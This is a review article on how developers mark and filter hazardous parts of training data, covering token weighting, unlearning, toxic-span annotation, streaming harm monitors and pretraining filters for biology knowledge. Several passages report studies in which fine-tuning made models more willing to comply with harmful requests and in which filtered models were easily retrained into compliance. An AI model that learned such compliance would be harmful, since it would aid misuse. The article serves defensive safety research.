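# Deciding which parts of a harmful training example carry the hazard

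## Tokens, spans and what it means for one to be hazardous

Large language models get their knowledge and habits from text. Some of that text could teach a model things its developers don't want it to know, such as how to make a biological weapon, or strengthen habits they don't want it to have, such as going along with harmful requests. Developers can leave such text out of the training data, train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, or teach the model to refuse. In each case they have to decide exactly what to treat as hazardous. This is difficult because a text on a dangerous subject consists mostly of ordinary language, including function words and stock phrases found in any other text, and many of its facts are useful in harmless neighbouring fields. Developers need to discard enough to remove the danger without also losing the ordinary language and useful facts.

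Much of the research uses a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject, often medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to limit models' medical knowledge while preserving their knowledge of biology. They could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities, but medical knowledge is measurable in fairly small ones.

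### How a model learns from each token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is zero if that probability was one, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

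Because the loss is a sum, a developer can change the contribution of any one token and leave the other terms alone. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, write the loss with a separate weight for each token. For a single text of $n$ tokens, their formula comes to this:

$$L(\theta) = w_1\ell_1 + w_2\ell_2 + \dots + w_n\ell_n, \qquad \text{where } \ell_i = -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid c_i)$$

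Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $c_i$ is its context, all the tokens before it. The model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, are $\theta$, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid c_i)$ is the probability that a model with those parameters gives the token given its context. The loss on one token is $\ell_i$, and the weighted loss on the text is $L(\theta)$. The loss on a whole training set is the sum over its texts. Each weight $w_i$ is zero or more, and in ordinary training every weight is 1. With a weight of 0, the model isn't trained to predict that token. A weight between 0 and 1 makes the token count for less, and a weight above 1 makes it count for more.

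Helm and colleagues wanted models that make better use of long documents, and safety was not their aim. But their point that choosing weights is a way of choosing data applies directly to safety work. Leaving out a whole document has the same effect as setting every weight in it to 0.

Excluding a single token is more complicated because each token in the formula is both a prediction target and part of the context for every later position. Loss masking sets the token's weight to 0, which removes the training signal to produce it but leaves it in the context. Token removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Rathi and Radford note that masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something about the masked words from their context. Removal avoids that risk but leaves gaps in the text.

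Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. The formula can't do this alone, because no weight of zero or more can push a probability down. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) describes the usual setup. The developer has a forget set of texts representing the knowledge to remove and a retain set representing what the model should keep. Training lowers the ordinary loss on the retain set. On the forget set it uses a different loss, in the simplest case the ordinary one with its sign reversed, so that each step makes those texts less probable.

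Applying that reversed loss to every token damages the model. In a sentence about an invented novelist whose books "are best sellers in the true crime genre", the model should forget the genre and the novelist's name, which Yüce and colleagues would class as forget-specific tokens. Words like "are" and "in the" are structural tokens, which the model would produce in such places even if it had never been trained on text about the novelist. Training it to avoid them doesn't help it forget and can harm its general ability to produce English.

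The same terms apply outside unlearning. In the medical experiments, medicine is the forget domain and everything else is the retain domain. Biology is the part of the retain domain closest to medicine. The boundary between the two domains is partly a convention. Rathi and Radford based theirs mostly on the topics of three medical examinations and benchmarks. They count virology and human physiology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or pregnancy. Another team could reasonably choose a different boundary, which would change which tokens count as mistakes.

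### Three meanings of "hazardous"

Calling a phrase in a training text hazardous can mean that a reader would find the words dangerous, that training on them increases a dangerous ability or tendency in the model, or that the model must not produce them. These meanings often coincide and are easy to confuse, but each can hold without the others.

Text can look unsafe to a reader but have little effect on the model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model to grade the safety of every example in Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning (the further training that turns a general model into an assistant). They then removed the worst-scoring fifth. The grading rubric was broad enough to penalize financial advice that lacked a disclaimer. A standard automated attack succeeded on 47.3% of harmful test requests when a small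 Qwen model was trained on the remaining examples, and on 47.7% when the same model was trained on all of them. Tulu 3 is fairly clean, so the removed fifth may have held little that was seriously harmful, but the safety grades were still a poor guide to how the text affected the model.

Training on text that nobody would object to can also weaken a model's safety. Reddy and colleagues next ranked the examples by a different test, which was whether training on each one would move the model's parameters in the same direction as training on unsafe answers. Removing the top fifth by that measure cut the attack's success to 37%. Arithmetic story problems, in which quantities pass through a series of prose sentences, were overrepresented among the mathematics problems removed. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive only, and they did not test whether story problems by themselves make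 a model less safe.

If harmless examples make a model less safe, they probably do so by changing its habits. A word problem teaches no dangerous facts, but it may reinforce the habit of answering any question immediately. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar change inside a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on harmless instructions. Its internal states still separated harmful requests from harmless ones about as clearly as before, but it had become more inclined to comply. The training sense of "hazardous" therefore has to cover tendencies as well as abilities. Toxicity filters miss such examples because they examine what a text is about.

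Words can be off limits for output but otherwise harmless. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about fictional authors while masking the loss on the authors' names. When they asked what one of these authors was best known for, the model gave the correct genre of novel but referred to the author as "she" instead of by name. The names wouldn't alarm a reader or give the model a dangerous skill. They stand in for material such as copyrighted text, which a developer may want a model to know about but not reproduce.

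Most filters try to control what training does by labeling text by its subject, which is close to the reader's sense of "hazardous." Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for tokens related to medical knowledge, while they want to remove whatever improves medical ability. The classifier will flag some tokens that have little influence on that ability and miss some that have a lot. They argue from their results that this substitute is good enough for medicine, which is believable because medical vocabulary is so distinctive. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add in *DETER* that even a filter built on measured influence only estimates what the finished model will learn from the remaining text.

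It is unclear how far the substitution holds elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has passed as benign. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some kinds of training data contribute far more than others to dangerous abilities, and filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. This is roughly what one would expect if filters recognise subjects, since a domain has terms to look for and a behaviour such as habitual compliance does not.

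### Where developers decide, and about how much text

Developers can act earliest when they choose the pretraining data, the very large body of text from which a model first learns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes running automated filters over the pretraining corpus to remove or redact sexual content and personal data. Beam's developers trained the model for safety separately afterwards, and they plan to use filters aimed at individual harms for later models.

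Unlearning usually comes after pretraining, when the model already has the knowledge and the developer has to pick out what to suppress, but the two can overlap. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents from the corpus and then, at intervals during pretraining, used the most medical of the removed documents to push the model away from medicine.

Fine-tuning and refusal training use much smaller sets of prompts and answers. Here, too, data can be selected token by token. The method in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores each token using two reference models, one with degraded safety and one tuned for the task. Refusal training includes harmful prompts on purpose, but a model may learn to refuse whenever it sees some harmless phrase from those prompts, which is called a refusal trigger.

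At any of these stages, the unit of decision can be a document, a span (a run of consecutive tokens, such as a phrase or sentence) or a token. Documents are the easiest to judge, and labelled ones are plentiful. But a model can learn from short passages within a document. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from English documents containing only occasional French quotations. A filter that worked on whole documents would have had to discard a lot of English to remove the French.

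Single tokens have the opposite drawback, since many are ambiguous on their own. "The virus spread through the ward" is about medicine and "the virus spread through the network" is about computing, but the sentences are identical until the last word. A list of forbidden words would treat "virus" the same way in both, as would a classifier that reads from left to right and has to label each word as it reaches it. Rathi and Radford therefore combined two models, one reading forwards and one backwards, so that the judgement on each token uses the context on both sides. They also wanted to capture whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", only the last word is medical by itself, but the three words together are a clinical instruction, so their labelling procedure spreads outwards from a clearly medical token to neighbours that show some sign of medical content.

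### Counting the mistakes on one page

Suppose a page of 200 tokens contains 20 medical ones, and the model should not learn medicine. A document filter either keeps the whole page, including the medical tokens, or drops it and loses the other 180. A token filter can do better than either, but it will make errors, which are measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter flags. With both at 0.9, the filter catches 18 of the 20 medical tokens and misses 2. It flags 20 tokens in total, so it also drops 2 harmless ones by mistake.

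| Choice | Medical tokens left in | Other tokens lost | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the page | 20 | 0 | 0 | none flagged |
| Drop the page | 0 | 180 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Filter by token | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The example is close to real conditions. Rathi and Radford's token classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.894, though the labels it was tested against were somewhat noisy. In their corpus of educational web pages, about 23% of documents had no medical tokens and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so had some medical tokens, but no more than a tenth, so a single label for the whole document would be wrong about part of it. Even in the documents that their document classifier flagged as medical, only half the tokens were medical.

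Developers can set a filter to flag more documents, so that it misses fewer hazardous ones but wrongly flags more harmless ones, or do the reverse. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues screened documents with a list of 6,178 technical terms connected with biological risk. The list caught about 98% of the documents it should have, but its precision (the share of flagged documents that were hazardous) was 58%, and only 44% on a broader mix of test documents.

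Precision also depends on how much of the text is hazardous, so a figure measured on one corpus may not hold for another. The token filter in the example drops 2 of 180 harmless tokens, or one in 90. On a page with 2 medical tokens and 198 others, the same filter will on average catch 1.8 medical tokens and wrongly drop 2.2 others, for a precision of 0.45. On a page with no medical tokens, every token it drops is a mistake.

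The counts also don't measure how much each error matters. Missing two tokens per page leaves two million across a million such pages, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as unclear whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, will need more extensive filtering. Safety measures can also cause collateral loss, destroying harmless abilities along with their target. These abilities tend to be closely related to the target. When Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of their corpus, their largest model's loss on correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions, which they had hoped to spare, and 0.03 for general questions.

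## Marking harmful spans by people, rules and language models

Measuring a filter's precision and recall requires a set of texts in which the hazardous parts are already marked. Developers compare the filter's choices with those marks, and often train the filter on similar ones. The marks come from people, simple rules or other language models, and all three sources produce errors. Most published work on marking spans concerns toxic language, such as insults, threats and hate speech, because ordinary readers can judge it without technical training.

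### People marking toxic comments

In 2021 a research competition made toxic span detection a popular task. Moderation software already flagged whole comments, and the organisers wanted it to highlight the words responsible. For *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) took comments that most raters had judged toxic and asked crowd workers to highlight the toxic word sequences. Workers who thought a comment was harmless, or toxic as a whole, were told to tick a box instead. Up to seven people read each comment, and a character counted as toxic if a majority had highlighted it. The result was 10,629 marked comments.

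A majority vote can erase marks. If three people find a comment insulting but highlight three different phrases, no phrase gets two votes, and the reference marks nothing as toxic. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that 6.1% of the training comments and 19.7% of the test comments have no marked span. One of the organisers' examples calls somebody a "despicable piece of trash", and the reference marks none of it. Voting may not be the only cause, since some comments are toxic through insinuation and contain no toxic phrase. Competitors also found errors, including harmless words marked, toxic words missed, and an insult marked in one place but not another in the same comment.

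Most of the marked spans were single words, such as "stupid" and "idiot". A list of words often marked in the training data scored 64.98% on the competition's version of F1, against 70.83% for the winning system. The small gap suggests that a system could score well mostly by recognizing abusive words. A system also scored zero on any comment where it marked something and the reference marked nothing, so one that always marked at least one word couldn't have scored above about 80%, however well it did on the other comments.

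### How far annotators agree

Without a set of right answers, researchers usually check labels by having several people mark the same text. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, did this for a dataset of nearly 300,000 examples merged from five earlier collections. They hired six undergraduates to label 11,498 of the examples for toxicity, the social group targeted, and the toxic span. Only three of the six were still available to label the spans.

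The students had to judge each text without knowing who wrote it or for whom. If a harmless reading came easily to mind, they were to label the text non-toxic. To mark spans, they had to choose the word or words that cause the toxicity. In the instructions' example, "We need to ignore the needs of disabled people", only "ignore" was marked.

After three rounds of training, the students' agreement was 0.56 for toxicity, 0.66 for target group and 0.55 for spans. These figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement people would reach by luck:

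$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between annotators, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. An alpha of 0.55 means that the students disagreed 45% as much as random labels would have, not that they agreed on 55% of the words. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, use 0.667 as the threshold for even tentative agreement. All three TRuST scores fall below it, though the score for target group is only just below.

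Calculating alpha for spans also requires a measure of how far apart two marks are, since they can partly overlap. Atil and colleagues used a distance called MASI, which starts from the share of words that two marks have in common and reduces that share less when one mark contains the other than when they only partly overlap. Suppose one student marks "idiot" in "You are such an idiot" and another marks all five words. They share one word in five, or 0.2. MASI multiplies this by two thirds because one mark contains the other, which gives a similarity of 0.13 and a distance of 0.87. Two marks with no words in common would have a distance of 1, so these students are counted as disagreeing almost completely, although both found the sentence toxic and marked the insult.

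This kind of disagreement could easily arise in TRuST, because the students marked either individual words or the entire sentence. They marked the entire sentence in 33% of the toxic examples, and when they marked individual words, they usually marked just one. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been more about how much to mark than about what was offensive.

The SemEval organisers found similar agreement with a different statistic, Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance. It averaged 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on larger ones. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that kappa needs a fixed list of items to compare, whereas annotators can mark any number of spans anywhere. The organisers avoided this problem by treating every character as an item. They considered the agreement reasonably high for such a subjective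 task.

People also disagree about spans in tasks other than marking toxicity. When Almaghout and colleagues compared people marking errors in translations, the F1 between two people's spans was at most 0.51, even though spans counted as matching if they shared a single character. Agreement can be higher, though. *MUTEX* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 and an alpha of 0.81 for toxic spans in Urdu, where annotators labelled every word. These figures aren't directly comparable with TRuST's, but they are a reason not to treat 0.55 as an upper limit.

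All of this concerns abuse, which most adults recognise. Annotators would probably find it no easier to agree on dangerous technical text, because they would need expert knowledge as well as a shared idea of where a span begins and ends.

### Language models as annotators

Language models are much cheaper than people and can follow the same written instructions. Atil and colleagues tested several against the students' spans. GPT-4o found 79% of the words the students had marked as toxic, but only 55% of the words it marked were ones the students had marked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 45% of the students' words, and 66% of the words it marked matched theirs. SpanBERT, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the students' marks, did best, with an F1 of 0.70. Atil and colleagues then used SpanBERT to mark spans in the roughly 287,000 examples that no student had labelled. Most of TRuST's span labels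 therefore come from a model that imperfectly reproduces the judgements of three students, who often disagreed with one another.

Models did somewhat better in other comparisons. Kasner and colleagues tested them on texts generated from data, such as weather reports, and on translations and propaganda. The models agreed only moderately with people, but their error rate was similar to that of skilled crowd workers. Detailed instructions helped. In a preliminary test, removing them lowered one Llama model's F1 score from 0.20 to 0.11. In 2026, Almaghout and colleagues tested newer models, though not the strongest available, and found that people still agreed with each other more than the models agreed with people on most kinds of span.

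Models also often give the wrong position for a span. Almaghout and colleagues asked models to quote each error and give its position, and for every model at least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted text. The researchers had to search for the quoted words and use the first match, which can be wrong if the same words occur more than once. Other researchers derive token labels from sparse autoencoders instead of asking a model for spans. These autoencoders break a model's internal state into simpler features.

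### FineHarm and its part-of-speech rule

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a streaming content monitor, which reads a language model's answer as the model writes it and can stop the model midway. They needed labels for long answers, but existing human-marked datasets consisted mostly of short posts, and marking long answers by hand would have been hard to do at scale. They therefore built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with responses, and labelled every token automatically.

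They first tried comparing two versions of one model, one trained to be safe and one "uncensored". They ran each harmful response through both and marked the tokens whose probability differed by a large margin, set at 0.5. They expected the safe model to give harmful words a much lower probability. But the two versions can also differ on harmless words. For example, the safe model may give "Sure" a low probability at the start of an answer because a refusal is more likely there.

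Li and colleagues next asked GPT-4o-mini to make each response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and treated the deleted words as harmful. One example in their prompt sensibly turned "insurance fraud or property theft" into "insurance or property". Another deleted "request" from a polite refusal, so the prompt may have encouraged bad labels. Li and colleagues read the output of both methods and found that neither gave reasonable labels.

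Li and colleagues settled on a rule with two main steps. A language model splits each response into sentences and labels each one harmful or harmless. Software then identifies the part of speech of every word in the harmful sentences. The rule marks what the researchers call notional words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) and leaves function words such as prepositions unmarked. Every word in a harmless sentence counts as harmless.

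| Harmful responses in FineHarm | Number | Sentences marked | Words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| To harmful prompts | 12,677 | 46.0% | 32.8% |
| To other prompts | 160 | 40.0% | 27.1% |

A typical harmful response to a harmful prompt has about 416 words, of which the rule marks about 136. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, the rule marks roughly seven in ten of their words. In TRuST, by contrast, a student usually marked either one word or everything.

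Li and colleagues compared the three methods by training a small monitor on each set of labels. The average F1 was 97.9% with the part-of-speech rule, 92.8% with deletion and 89.9% with the probability comparison. But these scores measure whether the monitor classified whole responses correctly, and a monitor can do that well even if its training labels marked the wrong words. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the rule finds the harmful words.

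### What the rule assumes

The rule depends first on the sentence labels, and the labelling model seems to have marked too many sentences as harmful. It was prompted to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive", which is broader than harmful. Li and colleagues then discarded any response whose sentence labels contradicted the label on the whole response. They started with 29,564 harmless responses and ended with 16,245. If that check accounts for the whole loss, the model had marked at least one sentence as harmful in nearly half of the harmless responses. The check doesn't remove such mistakes from harmful responses, which stay in the dataset even if several of their marked sentences are harmless.

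The labels on whole responses aren't certain either. Many of FineHarm's responses come from the WildGuard dataset. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled difficult WildGuard prompts that a strong guardrail model had misclassified, and they changed 27.5% of the labels from harmful to safe or the reverse. The error rate across the whole dataset is probably much lower, since it also includes easier prompts.

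Even with perfect sentence labels, the rule treats every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as carrying some of the harm, and the other words as carrying none. In the TRuST example about disabled people, it would mark "need", "ignore", "needs", "disabled" and "people". The instructions to the students marked only "ignore". Neither choice is quite right, because all five words are harmless on their own and the sentence is objectionable only because of how they are combined. A classifier trained on the rule's labels might learn to treat "disabled" as a sign of harm.

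Function words can matter too. If medicine is the forbidden subject and a text contains "Do not take these two tablets together", the rule would mark "take" and "tablets", which appear in many everyday sentences. It would skip "not", even though removing that word would reverse the advice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may miss complex aspects of meaning, but describe the labels as reasonably useful. That seems fair for a monitor that only has to detect that an answer is becoming harmful.

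The Sing Team at Ant Group inspected FineHarm by hand and reported "substantial noise" in its labels. Their *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) also raises a more basic objection, that harm often arises from a combination of words, so a single token has no stable label. For their own benchmark, they had a language model judge the first sentence of a response, then the first two together, and so on until it judged the text unsafe. They recorded the start of the last sentence added and manually checked a core set of 210 examples.

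*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a finer version of the same idea. Qwen3Guard's developers cut a response off after each token, had several models continue it, and looked for the point at which a large share of the continuations were unsafe. They labelled that token and everything after it unsafe. Both methods allow for context, but they identify when a response becomes harmful. That is little help to a developer who wants to mask or remove particular words from a training text, because the label also covers every later word, including ones like "the" and "of".

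### Scores measured against doubtful labels

Errors in a reference distort any score based on it. Suppose again that a page has 200 tokens, 20 of them truly hazardous, and that the reference marks 18 of those, misses 2 and wrongly marks 2 others. A perfect filter would score 0.9 on both precision and recall, while a filter that reproduced the reference's mistakes would score 1.0. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean that a filter imitates the labeller more closely, not that it judges hazard better.

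Random labelling errors tend to cancel out over a large training set, but a model can learn a consistent bias. Li and colleagues found that their monitor relied mainly on verbs and nouns when it stopped a response, and took this as a sign that FineHarm teaches models to attend to harmful actions and their objects. But one would also expect this of any model trained on labels that mark only notional words.

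An independent set of human marks gives a better test. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe parts were easy to locate. The monitor trained on FineHarm tended to stop responses before the first marked token. Training labels that mark too many tokens as harmful could cause this, but Li and colleagues also designed the monitor to anticipate harm, so the result doesn't show how much of the early stopping the labels caused.

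The choice of reference can hide large differences between systems. The Sing Team measured how often a system gives a harmful token a higher score than a harmless one. On FineHarm, their monitor and a version of Qwen3Guard tied at 0.955. On the Sing Team's manually checked benchmark, their monitor scored 0.960 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.868. The two benchmarks differ in their texts as well as their labels, and the Sing Team designed theirs to include long safe passages before the harm begins, which may favor their monitor.

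## Filtering whole documents out of pretraining data

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers need a filter that takes little compute per document. The fastest kind drops any document that contains a word on a banned list. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a large web corpus filtered with such a list, and found that the list had also removed harmless text, much of it about minorities. Words that appear in abuse of a group often appear in the group's own writing too, and a list matches both. Some recent filters still use word lists, but mainly to choose which documents a slower classifier should examine.

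### The word list and classifier in Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* aimed to produce models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal. Its word list came from 15,231 research papers that the makers of WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, had collected as examples of what a model should not know. Llama 3.3, a language model, went through each paper and extracted technical terms that would rarely appear in ordinary text. It then assessed each term by itself and discarded those with no clear connection to biological risk.

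Some of the remaining terms were common in ordinary biology. To exclude those, the researchers compared the hazardous papers with a larger set of general biology papers. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous papers, which left the list of 6,178 terms. Up to 60% of a term's occurrences could be in general papers, so it isn't surprising that the list flagged many harmless documents.

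The filter flags any document that contains two or more of the terms. In the tests described earlier, it caught nearly all the hazardous documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining corpus. The strictest version of the filter deletes all of these.

A less strict version passes the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story. So the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and they added web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores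 above the threshold.

The researchers set that threshold very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred removing harmless documents to missing harmful ones. They applied the classifier to the data for a final training stage, which contained more scientific and instructional text than the main corpus. The word list alone would have removed 9.36% of those documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. With a threshold of 0.5, the two steps removed 2.02% of the final-stage documents and 0.94% of the main corpus. If the classifier is roughly accurate at 0.5, about eight in nine of the documents that the list flagged in the main corpus were harmless.

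That is only an inference. The researchers did not measure the precision or recall of their filters on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They think false positives were common, and random samples of the removed documents support this. The two steps together discarded a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought. The basketball article mentions the pandemic only as the reason for the cancellation, but the filter removed the whole article, including the seeding rules.

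### What the filter did to the models

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models on hazardous biology with multiple-choice questions, after removing those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each possible answer without showing the model the other options. Guessing would score 25% either way. The general score in the table averages four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

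| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| List | List | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| List | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

Every version of the filter lowered scores on the hazardous questions, to about chance when the model couldn't see the answer options. The differences between versions are small and inconsistent, so the classifier spared many harmless documents without clearly weakening the filter. It also seems to have protected general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.92%. The score fell to 43.21% with the list alone and was 44.82% when the classifier checked the final-stage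 data. The apparent gain in the general average is less meaningful, because almost all of it comes from one test of predicting a passage's last word.

The researchers claim the models lost no ability outside biology, but this claim does not cover how much harmless biology the models lost. Medical papers made up much of what the filter removed. Two documents drawn at random from the removed research papers were a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease and a study of hepatitis B patients.

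The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous biology papers. Safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. But when a prompt contained the relevant information, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered one.

Filtering was less effective against harmful habits than against harmful knowledge. The researchers tested a smaller model that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can pick up a tendency to comply from almost anything. This fits the earlier finding that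 harmless examples can weaken a model's safety. However, the smaller model had only 1.7 billion parameters and may not be typical.

### Anthropic's filter and its threshold

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) covered a wider forget domain that included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a version of it without safety training answer hazardous ones. They then compared several classifiers on these answers. Sonnet itself, prompted with a written description of what to flag, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

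Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model scanned everything. In one variant, Sonnet helped with the classification as a second step. Unexpectedly, a model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated answers on which Sonnet had scored well. Sonnet's high score against a doubtful reference did not predict how the filter would affect a model. Adding a list of hazardous names didn't consistently help either, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents that contained them.

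The final filter therefore used the small model alone. It scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more documents, and the researchers trained models at several thresholds to see what was lost at each. When the threshold was too low, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

They chose a threshold of 0.939, at which accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is the source of the reported 33% reduction, which counts only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

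$$\text{share of the advantage kept} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, or 2.9 percentage points. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41% if both were off by that much in opposite directions. At this threshold, the researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code, prose or mathematics, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

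By the same formula, using the word list throughout in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the advantage when the model could see the answer options and all of it when it couldn't. The comparison is loose because the models, questions and forget domains differ. The teams also made opposite choices about which errors to risk. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier removed even slightly suspicious documents, while Anthropic's removed only those with a high score. The difference in thresholds probably explains some of the difference in effect, although scores from different classifiers aren't on a common scale.

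### Confining hazardous knowledge to a few parameters

If a filter misses a document, the model trains on it just as if there were no filter. Another approach keeps the hazardous text in the corpus, confines what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, and then deletes those parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) calls its version Selective Gradient Masking.

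A gradient specifies how training should adjust each parameter to lower the loss on a piece of text. Before training, the researchers reserve a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In their larger experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. They then treat three groups of text differently:

| Text | Reserved parameters | Other parameters |
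|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | In use and updated | In use but not updated |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | Switched off | In use and updated |
| Unlabelled | In use and updated | In use and updated |

The first rule keeps labelled hazardous text from changing the rest of the model. The second trains the model to handle ordinary text without the reserved parameters, so it still works after the developer sets them to zero.

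Unlabelled hazardous text can update every parameter, but much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the reserved parameters, an effect researchers call absorption. Once these parameters have begun to specialise, they contribute most to predicting similar text, and training adjusts them most strongly. When Shilov and colleagues removed the restrictions and measured the gradients, text from the forget domain produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than other text did, but it also produced sizeable gradients in the other parameters. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, so the explanation is incomplete.

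They measured how much escapes with a harmless stand-in, a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

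For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest here had only 64 million parameters. The test was also easy because Spanish and English have mostly different words, while hazardous and harmless biology papers share most of their vocabulary.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic label, so an article labelled as medicine could contain plenty of unlabelled biology. They compared masking against a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

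They converted the losses into computation to make them easier to interpret. A penalty of 95% means a model trained on unfiltered data could reach the same loss with 95% less training compute. A good filter produces a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
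| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters' penalties on general topics are negative because the models trained on filtered data received the same amount of training, but on a corpus with a larger share of general articles.

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Shilov and colleagues conclude that it offers a better trade-off than either filter, because at any given level of neighbouring knowledge during training, the masked model knew less biology. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology, and its model lost less than a fifth as much knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environment as the masked model did. A developer who cares about those subjects might well prefer the weak filter, unless the little extra biology it leaves is dangerous. It could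 be dangerous in a large model, which may need few examples to learn something harmful, but these models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities.

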